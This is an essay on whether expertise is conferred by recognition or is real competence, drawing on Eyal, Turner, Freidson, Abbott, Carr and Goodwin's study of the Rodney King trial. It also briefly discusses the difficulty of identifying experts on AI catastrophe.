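# Expertise as a socially conferred status, and who counts as an expert on AI catastrophe

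## What it means to say that expertise is conferred by others

In ordinary English, an expert is a person with special skill or knowledge in some field, and a person could have that expertise even if nobody noticed. Some sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers think this account leaves out the role of other people. An expert is usually recognized as one by somebody, such as a client, a court, a ministry, a profession or the public. On a *conferral view* of expertise, this recognition is part of what makes someone an expert.

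The social theorist Stephen Turner, the anthropologist E. Summerson Carr and the sociologist Gil Eyal have each developed an account close to the view that others confer expertise. Their accounts differ considerably, and Eyal denies outright that expertise is only a label that others attach. By contrast, realists such as the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans and the philosopher Alvin Goldman hold that expertise is real whether or not anyone recognises it.

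### The licensed plumber and the leaking pipe

In *The Crisis of Expertise*, Eyal (2019) tells a story about hiring a plumber. Eyal could have called other plumbers or followed amateur videos to do the job alone. Comparing the results directly would have meant fixing the same pipe more than once, so Eyal relied on an indirect sign, the plumber's licence. The plumber listened to the pipe, said it sounded cracked (Eyal heard nothing alarming), and replaced it, but the pipes kept leaking.

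*Competence* and *recognition* usually occur together, but they did not here. Competence is the ability to answer questions or do tasks in a field well, whether or not anyone notices, and a dry floor would have been evidence of it. Recognition is being treated as an expert by some audience, and the licence was one form of it.

A person can have competence, recognition, both or neither. A licensed plumber who stops the leak has both, and cases like that give nobody a reason to argue about what expertise is.

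Some people are competent but ignored. The philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson, in *Expertise and Society*, gives the mythical example of Cassandra, who told the truth and was not believed. Eyal retells a real example from research by the sociologist Brian Wynne. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and the government banned the slaughter and sale of sheep that grazed there. Its nuclear scientists predicted that the contamination would last no more than three weeks. The farmers correctly expected it to last far longer, and some sheep still had raised levels six years later. The scientists understood radioactive materials but knew little about the local soil and vegetation, or about where sheep graze and what they eat. The farmers knew a lot about some of this, but for a long time no official treated them as knowing anything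 relevant.

The plumber in Eyal's story is recognised but incompetent, at least at that job. Public officials can also be recognised without being competent. Eyal quotes an American article of 1928 that listed a health commissioner who had been a harness-maker, a utilities commissioner who had been a barber and a sanitation commissioner who had been a house mover. Their old trades do not prove that they did the new work badly, but they do show that an official title did not guarantee training. The last group has neither competence nor recognition, and almost everyone belongs to it for almost every trade.

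Goldman distinguishes a *reputational expert*, who has the reputation of an expert with or without the competence, from an *objective expert*, who has the competence with or without the reputation.

Recognition also depends on what the audience looks for. The American sociologist Eliot Freidson illustrated this with doctors in *Medical Personnel*, an encyclopedia article of the late 1960s. A village general practitioner depends on the opinion of patients, who apply lay standards, while a pathologist gets nearly all work through other doctors and so has to satisfy colleagues but can do without a bedside manner. Freidson hypothesised that doctors who depend on colleagues will keep closer to professional standards, although he admitted that the evidence was thin. If he was right, some kinds of recognition are better signs of competence than others.

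### Three claims of rising strength

The claim that recognition is "part of what makes someone an expert" can mean several things, and switching between them causes much confusion.

The weak claim is that recognition causally explains who gets the role of expert, such as who wins the contract, gets the seat on the committee or is invited to testify. A realist can accept this. Eyal reports the sociological finding that recognised experts may beat their rivals for reasons other than their actual skills. This finding makes sense only if there are actual skills distinct from those reasons.

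The middle claim is that the role of expert exists only in relation to clients or audiences. Grundmann (2016) argues for a version of this in *The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies*. For Grundmann, expertise is something that one person delivers at the request of another who needs guidance, usually to make a decision. A scientist who produces results for other scientists has knowledge, but acts as an expert only when somebody with a choice to make asks what to do. The client is then the main judge of the service. Grundmann cites Aristotle's remark that the guest is a better judge of a feast than the cook. The remark applies less well to pension advice, because a guest can judge a meal the same evening, while a client may not find out for thirty years that the advice was bad.

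Sociologists of government have made similar arguments. In *Governing (by) Expertise*, Gengnagel, Schmidt-Wellenburg and Lebaron (2025) discuss a historical study of experts who helped build the Turkish state between the world wars. These experts' authority depended on their standing in international circles and their links inside Turkey, and Gengnagel and colleagues conclude that expertise is a "relational capacity" and never a stable possession. On this view, being an expert takes at least two parties, whether the advice is good or bad.

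The strong claim is that recognition makes someone an expert, and that no further fact could make the recognition right or wrong. Grundmann quotes an early version from Martin, who in 1973 called expertness "an ascribed quality, a badge" that an expert can only receive from a client. Eyal describes a school of sociologists who similarly hold that what people do counts as expertise because they have gained recognition, rather than the reverse.

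The three claims differ in what they imply if everyone suddenly stopped recognizing a good structural engineer as an expert. If only the weak claim is true, the engineer loses work but remains an expert. If the middle claim is true, the engineer no longer has the role of an expert but still knows as much about bridges. If the strong claim is true, the engineer is no longer an expert, and the public cannot be mistaken about this.

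The strong claim sounds absurd when stated so baldly, but it has a harmless reading, on which "expert" names a status, as "judge" does. A judge is a judge because the proper authority appointed them, and a bad judge is still a judge. If "expert" works the same way, then the plumber was an expert, the Cumbrian farmers were not, and the interesting question is who was competent. Realists are troubled by the other reading, on which the audience also decides who is competent. Watson worries that rival groups could then each create their own experts without any objective criteria, and outsiders would have no basis for choosing between them.

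Expertise can also be social without being conferred. Watson explains that, for Collins and Evans, people become experts by spending a long time among experts and learning to talk and think as they do. This makes expertise social in origin without making it depend on anyone's opinion once a person has it. Watson compares this to running, where the fastest runner finishes first even though people invented seconds and minutes.

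Turner, Carr and Eyal do not all accept the same one of these three claims. The sections on their work cover which one each accepts.

### The sociology of the professions

English took the word "expertise" from French, where *une expertise* is an appraisal that experts carry out. Eyal recounts that when British merchants were in dispute with French customs in the late nineteenth century, the court ordered *une expertise* of their goods and gave the job to local merchants who were their direct competitors. The English word gradually came to mean something that a person has, and it became common only in the 1960s. Eyal's explanation is that people have little use for a noun naming what makes someone an expert as long as they agree on who the experts are. They start to use it when a new claimant to expert status appears. An early case was the argument, before and during Roosevelt's New Deal,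 over whether American courts should defer to government commissions as they deferred to individual experts.

The idea that expertise depends on recognition by others developed mainly in the study of professions such as medicine and law. Freidson distinguished two ways to define a professional. The first is as a particular kind of person, who has absorbed certain skills and values in training. The second is as whoever holds a certain status in the division of labour, and on this view the way the work is organised explains how that person behaves. Freidson leaned towards the second approach and had some evidence for it, though he called that evidence scanty and poor. The few studies then available had found at best a very weak link between doctors' education and how they later practised, and the setting in which a doctor worked seemed to matter more.

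Freidson (1989), in *Theory and the Professions*, describes how an occupation wins such a position. Soldiers and police officers can use force, but most workers have only their knowledge and skill, which influence other people only if those people value them. So an occupation that wants protection from competitors has to organise an association and persuade those who hold power, above all the state. Its leaders argue that the work is vital and that untrained people would do damage. They add that the knowledge is too difficult for outsiders to use or even to evaluate, and that members can be trusted to put clients before their own income.

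If the state agrees, members of the occupation get something close to a monopoly. In American medicine, it covers admitting patients to hospital, prescribing drugs and ordering laboratory tests. Members also gain the right to supervise and evaluate one another, which leaves outsiders few ways to check whether the original promises were true. Freidson thought that professions rarely, if ever, perform as well as they claim.

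Eyal sums up this tradition in terms of supply and demand. A profession controls the supply of expertise through training and certification. It controls demand when it can define what clients need, or get organisations to employ certified staff as a condition of accreditation. Limiting the number of practitioners can keep fees up, but Freidson put less weight on their number than on the security of an exclusive right to practise. Later research gives some support to this view. *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages, but does increase access* (2017), a research summary on Work in Progress, a blog about the sociology of work, reports that licensing brought more people into occupations, particularly from disadvantaged groups. It also describes the licence as a signal that works for as long as it remains legitimate, as Eyal did with the plumber's licence.

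The American sociologist Andrew Abbott shifted attention from single professions to the contests between them. Abbott's central term is *jurisdiction*, a group's accepted control over a kind of task, such as doctors' control over diagnosis. *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986) compares English and American lawyers and presents competition over work as the determining fact in the history of professions. The cases in Abbott's book *The System of Professions* (1988) include the struggle between psychiatrists and social workers over the right to treat the mentally ill.

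But Abbott thought a profession needs more than recognition. In a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), he argues that licences and ethics codes are easy to obtain, because beauticians can get licences and estate agents can write ethics codes. A profession survives through abstract knowledge, which allows it to redefine problems as its own. Medicine did this with alcoholism, hyperactivity in children and obesity, whereas the railway surgeons, who tied themselves to one setting, have disappeared.

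All this is strong evidence for the weak claim, because it shows in detail that organisation, persuasion and law help to settle who gets treated as an expert. It is much poorer evidence for the strong claim. A history of how doctors won control of diagnosis doesn't establish whether they were better at it than their rivals, which researchers can investigate by counting the patients who recovered.

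### Eyal's table of theories

Eyal sorts theories of expertise by whether they place it inside individuals or outside them, and by whether they define it as explicit, abstract rules or as tacit knowledge (practical know-how that its owner cannot fully put into words).

| | Explicit, abstract knowledge | Tacit, practical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside individuals** | Early AI and expert-systems research | Phenomenology and the critique of AI (Hubert Dreyfus) |
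| **Outside individuals** | Sociology of the professions (Abbott, Freidson) | Distributed cognition (Edwin Hutchins) and actor-network theory (Bruno Latour) |

The builders of early expert systems interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules for a computer. MYCIN, a program that helped doctors choose antibiotics for severe infections, had about 500 rules. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that beginners follow rules, while an expert sees at once what a particular situation calls for. Abbott and Freidson belong at the lower left because they treat expertise as a quality that others attribute to a professional, and the knowledge behind it as belonging to the profession as a whole.

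Researchers at the lower right study how people and equipment do a job together. Hutchins's example was the airline cockpit, where pilots don't have to remember critical speeds because small markers on the airspeed dial let them see how close the needle is to each one. In Latour's actor-network theory, too, devices as well as people help get a task done.

Eyal thinks that the four camps have since moved towards one another. AI researchers found that experts could not state all their rules, and began to study the expert in context. Collins and Evans started from skills that individuals really possess, and then described *interactional expertise*, the ability to speak a field's language fluently without being able to do its work. People acquire it only through long contact with specialists, so it depends on a group. Eyal's own theory, which treats expertise as a network that makes a task possible,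 starts from the sociology of the professions and also arrives at a position between the camps.

Turner, Carr and Goldman are not in Eyal's table, and they fit it only roughly because the choice between rules and tacit skill is not their main subject. Goldman goes in the upper row, with those who locate expertise in the individual. Turner goes in the lower row, near the sociologists of the professions, because an audience's acceptance is so important in his account. Carr probably belongs at the lower right, since she is interested in what people do and say in front of others.

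The lower row also combines two ideas that should be kept separate. Expertise might lie outside the individual because it depends on what an audience thinks, or because it is spread over several people and their instruments. The markers on the airspeed dial are an example of the second, since they work whatever an audience thinks of them. So a person can hold that expertise lies outside the individual and still reject the strong claim about recognition, which is why it is a mistake to read Eyal as saying that experts are whoever people say they are.

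### AI catastrophe as a hard case

*AI catastrophe* means harm from advanced AI on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. On any of these views, it is hard to say who can speak about it with authority. No such event has happened, so nobody has a record of predicting or preventing one. The Cumbrian farmers could wait for the next readings from their sheep, but a correct forecast of human extinction could not be confirmed afterwards. The field is young, and no licensing board or professional association has recognised authority over it. Computer scientists, philosophers, economists and professional forecasters all claim to speak for it, and each group knows part of the problem. Eyal observes that new technology keeps producing problems on which "nobody is expert", although governments have no legitimate way to deal with them except by calling on expertise.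 People may be recognised as experts on such problems long before anyone can test their competence, and the usual signs of competence, such as a professorship or a successful career building AI systems, may reflect skill at something else.

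## Turner: an expert is someone whose authority an audience accepts

Stephen Turner approaches expertise as a problem for liberal democracy. In theory, citizens govern themselves by discussing public matters in terms they can all follow, but their governments depend on experts whose reasoning most citizens cannot follow. In *What is the Problem with Experts?*, Turner (2001) identifies two difficulties with this dependence, one about the equality of citizens and one about the neutrality of the state.

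Expertise undermines equality if it makes citizen rule a sham. People who cannot judge an argument about reactor safety or interest rates can still vote, but somebody else effectively decides. In *Expertise, “Scientification,” and the Authority of Science*, Turner finds this worry in the eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet, who believed that society would advance only if the most enlightened people ruled, and recognised that this conflicted with democracy. Condorcet also wanted the state to support science while leaving scientists free to run it themselves.

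State support for science raises a problem for liberal neutrality. A liberal state should not take sides between its citizens' opinions, so it doesn't tell them which church to attend. Yet it pays for research, relies on the results and gives scientists' opinions a weight that it denies to a preacher's. Those opinions often favour one side. Turner (2007) points out in *Political Epistemology, Experts, and the Aggregation of Knowledge* that Darwin's theory contradicts the Christian account of creation. Claims about the human contribution to climate change help those who want the state to regulate the economy extensively. A government that acts on such claims takes a side, even if the claims are true.

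Some critics conclude that the two ideals cannot survive. Followers of the French philosopher Michel Foucault hold that expert power and state power are inseparable, so a neutral state is impossible. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that expert cultures make democratic discussion impossible. Turner rejects both conclusions because of his view of what expertise is.

### Authority that people can refuse

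Turner's key term, *cognitive authority*, is the standing that leads others to accept a person's claims without checking them. He takes his understanding of it from the American sociologist Robert Merton. It differs from the authority of an office. Origgi's *What Is An Expert That A Person May Trust Her?* (2015) explains the difference using the philosopher R. B. Friedman's distinction between being "in authority" and being "an authority". A traffic officer is in authority and can tell drivers to stop, whatever they believe. Patients believe what a cardiologist tells them about their hearts because the cardiologist is an authority on the subject.

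Nobody has authority unless someone accepts it. If expertise were a possession, like money, public opinion would not affect who had it, and citizens would have to live with the inequality. Because authority depends on acceptance, one can ask whether an audience accepts a particular expert's authority as rightful, and how it came to do so. The process of coming to accept authority as rightful is called *legitimation*. For Turner, Merton's idea appears to solve at least part of the problem, because it returns the final decision to the people who accept or reject what experts tell them.

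Audiences reject many claims to expertise. Phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, drew large audiences in the early nineteenth century and have almost none today. Many other people who claim expertise never gain an audience.

Turner's argument is a better defence of democracy than of the public's judgement. It is about whether citizens keep some control over experts, so he does not need to show that they use that control well. People accept cognitive authority without checking it, so they can give it to the wrong person, and an authority they consider legitimate can still be mistaken.

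### Five kinds of expert

Turner sorts experts mainly by who accepts their authority. Origgi lists Turner's five kinds of expert, which appear below with short names and the people who usually pay them.

| Kind of expert | Examples | Audience | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally acknowledged | Physicists, doctors | Nearly everyone in a society | Governments, employers, patients, insurers |
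| Personally followed | Authors of self-help books, consultants | Individuals who have chosen them | Those individuals |
| Sectarian | Theologians | Members of one sect | The sect |
| Subsidised | Think-tank staff, researchers at foundations with a political agenda | The public | Parties who want the public to accept the opinion |
| Officials' experts | Specialists in public administration | Officials with discretionary power | Public budgets, sometimes foundations |

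Physicists are generally acknowledged experts. Hardly anyone outside physics can check a calculation in quantum mechanics, but anyone can see that a nuclear bomb explodes or that a phone finds its position by satellite, and these visible results give physicists authority with the public. Competence enters Turner's account through such results. A bomb designed on a badly mistaken theory of fission would not go off, so the public is responding to something physicists can actually do.

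But people who have seen the bomb work tend to believe physicists on other matters too, including some where there are no results to see. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, was as widely recognized as any living physicist when the American government was deciding whether to develop a hydrogen bomb. Turner recounts that Oppenheimer insisted on technical grounds that it was unfeasible, an opinion that also helped one side of a political dispute. Other physicists found a workable design in 1951, and the United States tested it the next year. Oppenheimer's doubts had concerned an earlier design, so they hardly showed incompetence, but his success with the atomic bomb had not made him a reliable guide to the hydrogen bomb.

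A single failed experiment would not make the public stop accepting physicists' authority. That would probably take a long run of visible failures, or the discovery that physicists had hidden some. It is harder to tell whether people have stopped accepting doctors' authority, because the law often leaves them nowhere else to go. Patients who doubt their doctor but need a prescription still go to the surgery. Freidson's history of the medical monopoly is a reason to be careful about treating their attendance as consent.

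**Personally followed experts**, such as a self-help author, win their audience one person at a time. Readers try the advice, and some feel better and tell their friends. Those who feel no better can stop buying the books. These experts therefore face the most direct test of all, but it is a poor test of competence. Back pain, for example, often goes away by itself within a few weeks, and a client who saw a massage therapist in the meantime may well credit the therapist.

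Theologians are **sectarian experts**, accepted only by members of their own sect, often because those members grew up in it. Like physicists, theologians train for years, speak for an organised body, and reason in ways outsiders cannot easily follow. But they have nothing comparable to the atomic bomb to show unbelievers. Members can withdraw their acceptance by leaving the sect, or by splitting it and following a rival. This is compatible with a liberal state as long as the state does not impose the sect's beliefs on everyone else.

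### Experts with a sponsor

Subsidised experts address the public, but their money comes from a sponsor who wants the public to accept their opinion as authoritative. A think tank that the public ignores can therefore go on publishing reports for as long as its donors are willing to pay, whereas a self-help author who loses their readers goes out of business.

Sponsors have also helped create the signs by which the public recognises expertise. In the late nineteenth century, social reform movements claimed expert knowledge. Turner (2015) describes in *Social Scientists as Experts and Public Intellectuals* how the Rockefeller philanthropies then helped shift the emphasis to building professions that depended on academic knowledge and certification. Think tanks that drew on academic social science also developed. A newspaper reader who sees a professor's name on a report has some reason to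 take it seriously, but may not know who paid for the report or how many other professors the sponsor passed over.

The public may stop accepting a subsidised expert when news about the sponsor comes out. American cigarette manufacturers set up a research committee in 1954, when evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was mounting. It gave grants to real scientists, and for years its statements helped to persuade smokers that the question was still open. The release of the industry's internal documents destroyed its credibility, and a legal settlement with the American states closed its successor in 1998. Citizens eventually withdrew their acceptance, largely as a result of lawsuits, but it took more than forty years. Rival sponsors can speed up this process by paying for experts on the other side, although a public that hears two paid experts contradict each other may stop listening to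 both.

People also disagree about who belongs in this category, because membership depends on whether the sponsor has an interest in one particular answer. Physicists, for example, live largely on government money, and a government may want the public to believe what they say about nuclear power. Opponents of climate policy often describe climate scientists as subsidised experts, working for governments that want an excuse to regulate. Most other people put them with the physicists. Turner's categories help explain what the two sides are arguing about, but only evidence about the climate can show whether the scientists are right.

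### Experts who advise officials

Discretion is the freedom a law leaves to an official. For example, a statute may require an agency to keep drinking water safe but let the agency decide how much arsenic to allow. An expert who persuades the agency in effect makes a rule for everyone who drinks the water, without persuading any of them.

Public administration itself became a field of expertise of this kind in the United States. Charles Merriam, who advised the Rockefeller philanthropies on social science, helped give it the structure that American medicine had recently acquired, with professional degrees, certificates, university research and a ranking from experts down to practitioners. State agencies then began to require the certificates for jobs. In such a system, officials accept the experts' views partly because the same experts trained them. Origgi describes bureaucracies that go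 further by appointing themselves the experts on a question and then choosing the solution by their own criteria and procedures.

These experts seem to escape legitimation altogether. Readers can close a self-help book and believers can leave a sect, but citizens cannot opt out of a regulation, and they may never learn that an expert influenced it. This case also fits the views of Foucault's followers best, because the power of experts here looks like the power of the state.

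Turner therefore makes his defence of liberal democracy depend on this case. He argues that officials' experts do need public acceptance, but get it indirectly. Elected bodies give officials their discretion and can take it back. Sometimes voters hand over the power knowingly, as when American cities chose professional administrators to stop politicians from giving the jobs to their friends. The public judges the arrangement under which the agency listens to the expert, though it never judges the expert's claims about arsenic. Turner concludes that expertise and liberal democracy can coexist in principle.

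Origgi is less reassured than Turner that expertise and liberal democracy coexist well in practice. She argues that expertise solicited and used by political powers violates the neutrality on which liberal thought depends. One of her examples is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American and British governments justified with assessments that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. Both governments still won their next elections, because voters had many other things to consider. An election is a clumsy way to withdraw acceptance from one group of experts, and it could not have undone the war.

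Courts are also a clumsy way to control experts. In 2009 a group of experts met to assess the risk of a major earthquake around the Italian town of L'Aquila, and by Origgi's account they clearly underestimated it. The earthquake came within days and killed about 300 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012, and an appeal court cleared the scientists two years later. These cases don't refute Turner, because his argument requires only that public control be possible, but they do suggest that it often comes after the damage is done.

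### How strong a claim Turner makes

Turner clearly accepts the weak claim that recognition helps explain who gets the role of expert. His five kinds of expert also commit him to the middle claim, that the role exists only in relation to an audience. If being an expert means having authority with somebody, then a theologian can be an expert to one congregation and a crank to another without contradiction.

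Origgi's account is narrower than Turner's. She says that experts get their authority from political stakeholders who have an interest in delegating some of their own. This fits subsidised experts and experts whose audience is officials, but it leaves out the self-help author, whose readers delegate no political authority. Turner's wider notion of an audience covers all three.

The strong claim is that recognition makes someone an expert and no further fact could make the recognition wrong. Turner can accept this about authority. If nearly everyone believes what physicists tell them, physicists have cognitive authority, and it makes no sense to say that everyone is mistaken about that. He need not accept the claim about competence, and his treatment of physics counts against it. Visible results can give people a reason to trust physicists only if the results are evidence of something other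 than that trust. His later writing on expert failure also assumes that a whole body of recognised experts can be wrong.

Still, competence plays a small part in the classification. In 1348 the medical faculty of Paris, which was as well recognised as any body of experts in Europe, told the king of France that a conjunction of Saturn, Jupiter and Mars three years earlier had caused the plague. Judged by audience size alone, those physicians belong with modern physicists among the generally acknowledged experts. Turner can separate the two groups only by considering why their audiences believe them, and his five categories do not reflect how good those reasons are.

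### Barriers to entry

Turner returned to the question of how audiences choose in his response to the economist Roger Koppl, who defines an expert as anyone paid for an opinion. According to two other contributors to Cosmos + Taxis' *Symposium on Roger Koppl's Expert Failure* (2019), Koppl prefers this to the usual definition, a person with expertise, because everyone knows something that others don't, so the usual definition would make everyone an expert. Koppl wants more competition between experts and blames their failures partly on barriers to entry, the obstacles that keep new sellers out of a market.

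Turner replied that expertise is hard to separate from barriers to entry. He wondered how an expert would persuade anybody to pay if anyone could claim to be an expert. He remembered passing a lawyer's office in Miami and seeing the floor covered with advertisements from people offering to testify as expert witnesses. Even in this seemingly open market, the advertisements listed qualifications, which buyers want because they shut out people who lack them.

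He had a similar experience outside a hotel conference room, where a medical research committee had left a pile of applicants' CVs. Most of them listed a full page or more of prizes, some going back to science fairs in primary school. Each prize meant that someone had judged the applicant favorably. Turner calls such judges second-order experts because their expertise is in certifying other people's expertise. Their approval matters only if the next audience trusts them, so that audience still has to decide which judges to believe.

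This fills a gap in the 2001 account. An audience that cannot assess a claim can still look for a certificate, and much of what Turner calls acceptance is acceptance of the certifier. Acceptance can therefore go wrong for reasons unrelated to competence. When American estate agents organised themselves as "Realtors", they excluded people by race, and in 1947 Black agents founded a professional body with its own certificate and called themselves "Realtists". Customers could take either certificate as a sign that an agent was qualified, and there were two mainly because of segregation rather than any difference in competence.

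The barriers tend to make experts think alike, because the same bodies train, certify and discipline them all. But removing the barriers would leave customers with little basis for judging experts. Turner did not claim to have a solution.

### Selinger's question about academics

*The Politics of Expertise* (Turner 2013) collects case studies and theoretical papers on how institutions connect the distribution of knowledge with the distribution of power. The philosopher Evan Selinger reviewed it the following year in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, and asked how academics' expert knowledge is to reach public discussion. Turner replied in the next issue, in *Thinking Epistemically about Experts and Publics* (2014), agreeing that the question was important and that several of his essays had touched on it without developing it fully. He added that it was only part of the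 problem of expertise, and thought the book's basic ideas could be used to address it in more detail.

Academics are an awkward case for Turner's account, which defines experts by their audiences. Most academics write for colleagues, who can judge the work but already know the field. A historian of banking may understand financial panics better than anyone on television but have no authority with the public, which has never heard of him or her. On Turner's account, the historian has knowledge and a small professional audience, but needs another audience before that knowledge can affect a public decision.

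The historian can reach that audience by the routes Turner had already described, but each has a drawback. Joining a think tank means taking on its sponsor's interests, and advising a finance ministry means speaking mainly to officials. The historian can also write popular books. Turner notes that public intellectuals, who address neither professions nor bureaucrats, remained important even after think tanks appeared. But a public intellectual has to win over readers who cannot check the work, and the qualities that attract them, such as a clear style and a confident manner, are not the ones that earned the historian the respect of colleagues.

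## Carr: expertise is something people do in front of others

While Turner is mainly concerned with whose acceptance an expert needs, E. Summerson Carr focuses more on what people do to come across as experts. A historian of banking who goes on television to explain a financial panic has to do things that viewers will take as expert, such as comparing the panic with the right earlier crisis and using technical terms without stumbling. Carr calls such conduct, especially the talk, *enactment*.

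Carr's *Enactments of Expertise* (2010) reviews the anthropological research on expertise. She holds that anthropologists study what experts do rather than what they possess, even in the many places where people think of expertise as a possession. English speakers say that a surgeon "has" expertise, but an anthropologist in the operating theatre would record how the surgeon holds an instrument, names a tissue for the students and answers a nurse's question.

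Carr describes expertise as both interactional and ideological. It is interactional because it involves objects as well as the people who produce and use knowledge. A wine critic, for example, needs both wine and an audience. It is ideological because societies rank some ways of knowing above others, and these changing rankings help decide what counts as expert. Carr does not use the word to mean political bias. The Paris physicians who blamed the plague on the planets were using astrology, which medieval universities taught. A doctor who gave the same explanation today would not be accepted as an expert.

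### Four processes on an archaeological dig

Carr identifies four processes that make up expertise: socialisation, evaluation, institutionalisation and naturalisation. The anthropologist Charles Goodwin's research has a good example of each. In *Professional Vision* (1994), he used videotape to study how students at an American field school learned to see what archaeologists see in dirt.

*Socialisation* is how people become familiar with a class of objects and learn to show others that familiarity. On a dig, the objects include stains and layers in the soil. When a wooden post that held up a roof rots away, it leaves a patch of slightly different colour called a post mould. Students learn to judge colour by wetting some dirt on a trowel and holding it behind the holes in a Munsell chart, a standard book of colour samples. They also taste the dirt to find out how sandy it is. In one recording,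 a professor, Ann, is drawing a map from measurements that a student, Sue, reads out. Ann asks for a measurement wherever there is "a change in slope". Sue knows what the words mean but has trouble finding such a place, so Ann comes over and points to where the ground stops being flat.

*Evaluation* sets up differences in standing between people, and between people and objects. A wine critic who calls a bottle mediocre ranks the wine and also claims a better palate than the people who enjoyed it. On the dig, Ann could see the tape measure moving to the wrong place, so she told Sue she was doing it wrong before Sue had read out a number. Sue hesitated, said "Oh" and accepted the correction. The exchange took a few seconds and made clear that Ann was entitled to judge Sue's work.

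*Institutionalisation* organises ways of knowing and gives some of them authority. Archaeologists worldwide use the Munsell chart, and the students at the field school enter their results on a form with fixed categories. Goodwin points out that a farmer looking at the same dirt would see soil suited to particular crops. The farmer may be right, but the form's categories are colour, consistency and texture.

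*Naturalisation* makes expertise look like something a person has rather than something they do. The samples in the chart are glossy and dirt isn't, many soils fall between two samples, and two students looking at the same dirt sometimes disagree. They still have to choose a colour, and someone who reads the form later will see only that choice, not the doubt behind it. Similarly, people who see the finished map may credit the archaeologist with a trained eye and never think of the chart, the tape measure or the corrections.

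Carr accepts the weak claim, that recognition helps explain who gets the role of expert. She also calls expertise inherently interactional, which brings her close to the middle claim, that the role exists only in relation to others. A doctor alone on an island who sets their own broken leg has competence but no audience, and it is hard to see where this case fits in Carr's account.

It is less clear whether she accepts the strong claim that recognition alone makes someone an expert. She can study what people do without implying that they possess no expertise. But saying that people turn performances into possessions by naturalising them suggests that the possession is an illusion. The dig supports the more modest reading. Sue had trouble finding a change in slope, and Ann was teaching her to do it. If the lesson worked, Sue could use the ability in the next trench even if Ann wasn't watching.

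### The Rodney King tape

Goodwin's other case, the Rodney King trial, had much higher stakes. On 3 March 1991 a man in a nearby apartment filmed Los Angeles police officers beating King, a Black motorist they had stopped for speeding. Linder, in *The Trials of Los Angeles Police Officers' in Connection with the Beating*, cites polls in which more than 90% of the city's residents who had seen the tape thought the police had used excessive force. Four officers went on trial in 1992. The prosecution presented the tape as objective evidence that needed no explanation. The defence called experts to explain it, and the jury convicted none of the officers.

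These experts used a *coding scheme*, a set of categories for sorting what they saw, much like the archaeologists' form. The police academy taught it as a guide to using force. Officers escalate force if a suspect is aggressive and de-escalate if the suspect cooperates. One expert applied this to the tape and found ten separate uses of force where most viewers had seen one long beating. Each had its own escalation, de-escalation and "assessment period". When an officer on the tape hit King again, the expert agreed that a period of de-escalation had ended. A defence lawyer also showed the jury a chart of police tools and put kicks on the same level as the metal baton.

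Under this scheme the question was whether King was being aggressive, so the jurors had to study his body and could largely ignore the officers. Commentators considered Sergeant Charles Duke, a police expert on the use of force, the most persuasive witness. The prosecutor asked Duke about a moment when King, lying face down, seemed to be moving into position for handcuffing and an officer was reaching for the handcuffs. Duke answered that King was starting to be aggressive. Touching the screen, Duke pointed out a foot lying flat and a bend in the leg, and added, "The buttocks area has started to rise." When the prosecutor later asked whether it concerned him that someone had stepped on the back of King's neck, Duke said it did not.

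One defence lawyer also enlarged and cropped frames from the tape, mounted them in a row and laid white outlines of King's body over them. Goodwin compares these outlines to the line archaeologists draw around a post mould with a trowel. Both help other people see a shape they might have missed, but make it harder to see anything else.

Goodwin and Goodwin (1997), in *Contested vision*, describe the result as a close examination of King's body for signs of aggression instead of pain. At least one juror seems to have adopted the defence's view. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that this juror explained that King had been in control at all times, as the defence had argued.

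It is harder to show that the coding scheme produced the verdict. Another juror cited the judge's instructions, under which the jury had to choose the innocent explanation if two were reasonable. The jury also had no Black members. Goodwin's best evidence is a second trial, in federal court in 1993, where the jury saw the same tape but convicted two of the four officers. This time the prosecution offered its own way of seeing the tape. It argued that King's leg had jerked because his muscles reacted to being hit with a metal club. It also pointed out that the officers who weren't hitting King looked relaxed, and that a slightly built officer had gone in alone to handcuff King, who was supposedly a dangerous giant. The different verdict suggests that the coding scheme mattered, but the charges and the jurors were different too, and King testified at the second trial.

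King still could not testify about whether the force was unreasonable, because he lacked expertise in the use of force. Here institutionalisation decided who could speak. The police are a profession, so an officer who was not at the scene can tell a court what officers see when they look at a suspect. Nobody can appear as an expert on what people beaten by the police see, because those people don't form a profession. When the prosecutor asked what King had been perceiving, Duke replied that he had never been a suspect and did not know.

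### Whether Duke saw wrongly

Goodwin calls a profession's shared way of seeing *professional vision*. He insists that "all vision is perspectival" and warns against treating the defence's case as a set of tricks that distorted an otherwise neutral view. Nishizaka's (2024) encyclopedia entry, *Professional vision*, likewise explains the term as the idea that no vision is neutral, including scientific vision. If so, it may seem that nobody could say Duke was mistaken, only that he saw the tape as a police officer.

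But Duke was making several claims, and they need different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check the tape to see whether King's leg bent. Why it bent depends on King's muscles and intentions, not on what the police academy teaches. Duke was also describing how trained officers would interpret the movement, and he could have been right about that even if King was only flinching. The defence most needed this last claim, because the trial depended on what the officers could legitimately have perceived.

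Evidence from outside the coding scheme can therefore show that an expert is wrong. The second trial included a dispute about whether King had broken bones in his face by falling. According to the Los Angeles Times report *King Struck on Head by Baton, Expert Says*, the prosecution's main medical expert testified that a fall would also have scraped the skin and damaged the nose and eyebrows, and concluded that three or four baton blows had caused the fractures. Doctors have a professional vision of their own, but whether a face has scrapes on it doesn't depend on that vision. The medical evidence did not settle what King's leg was doing, and perhaps no evidence could have.

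Archaeologists are in a better position than the jurors, who could not question the experts at all. An archaeologist who doubts that a stain is a post mould can cut down through it, since a rotted post and an old tree root usually leave different shapes. Ann also found out quickly when Sue had misunderstood, because Ann needed Sue's numbers to draw her map. So Goodwin's account allows that an expert can be wrong, but his method, closely studying how people get others to see something, is not designed to find out when one is.

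### Critics and consultants

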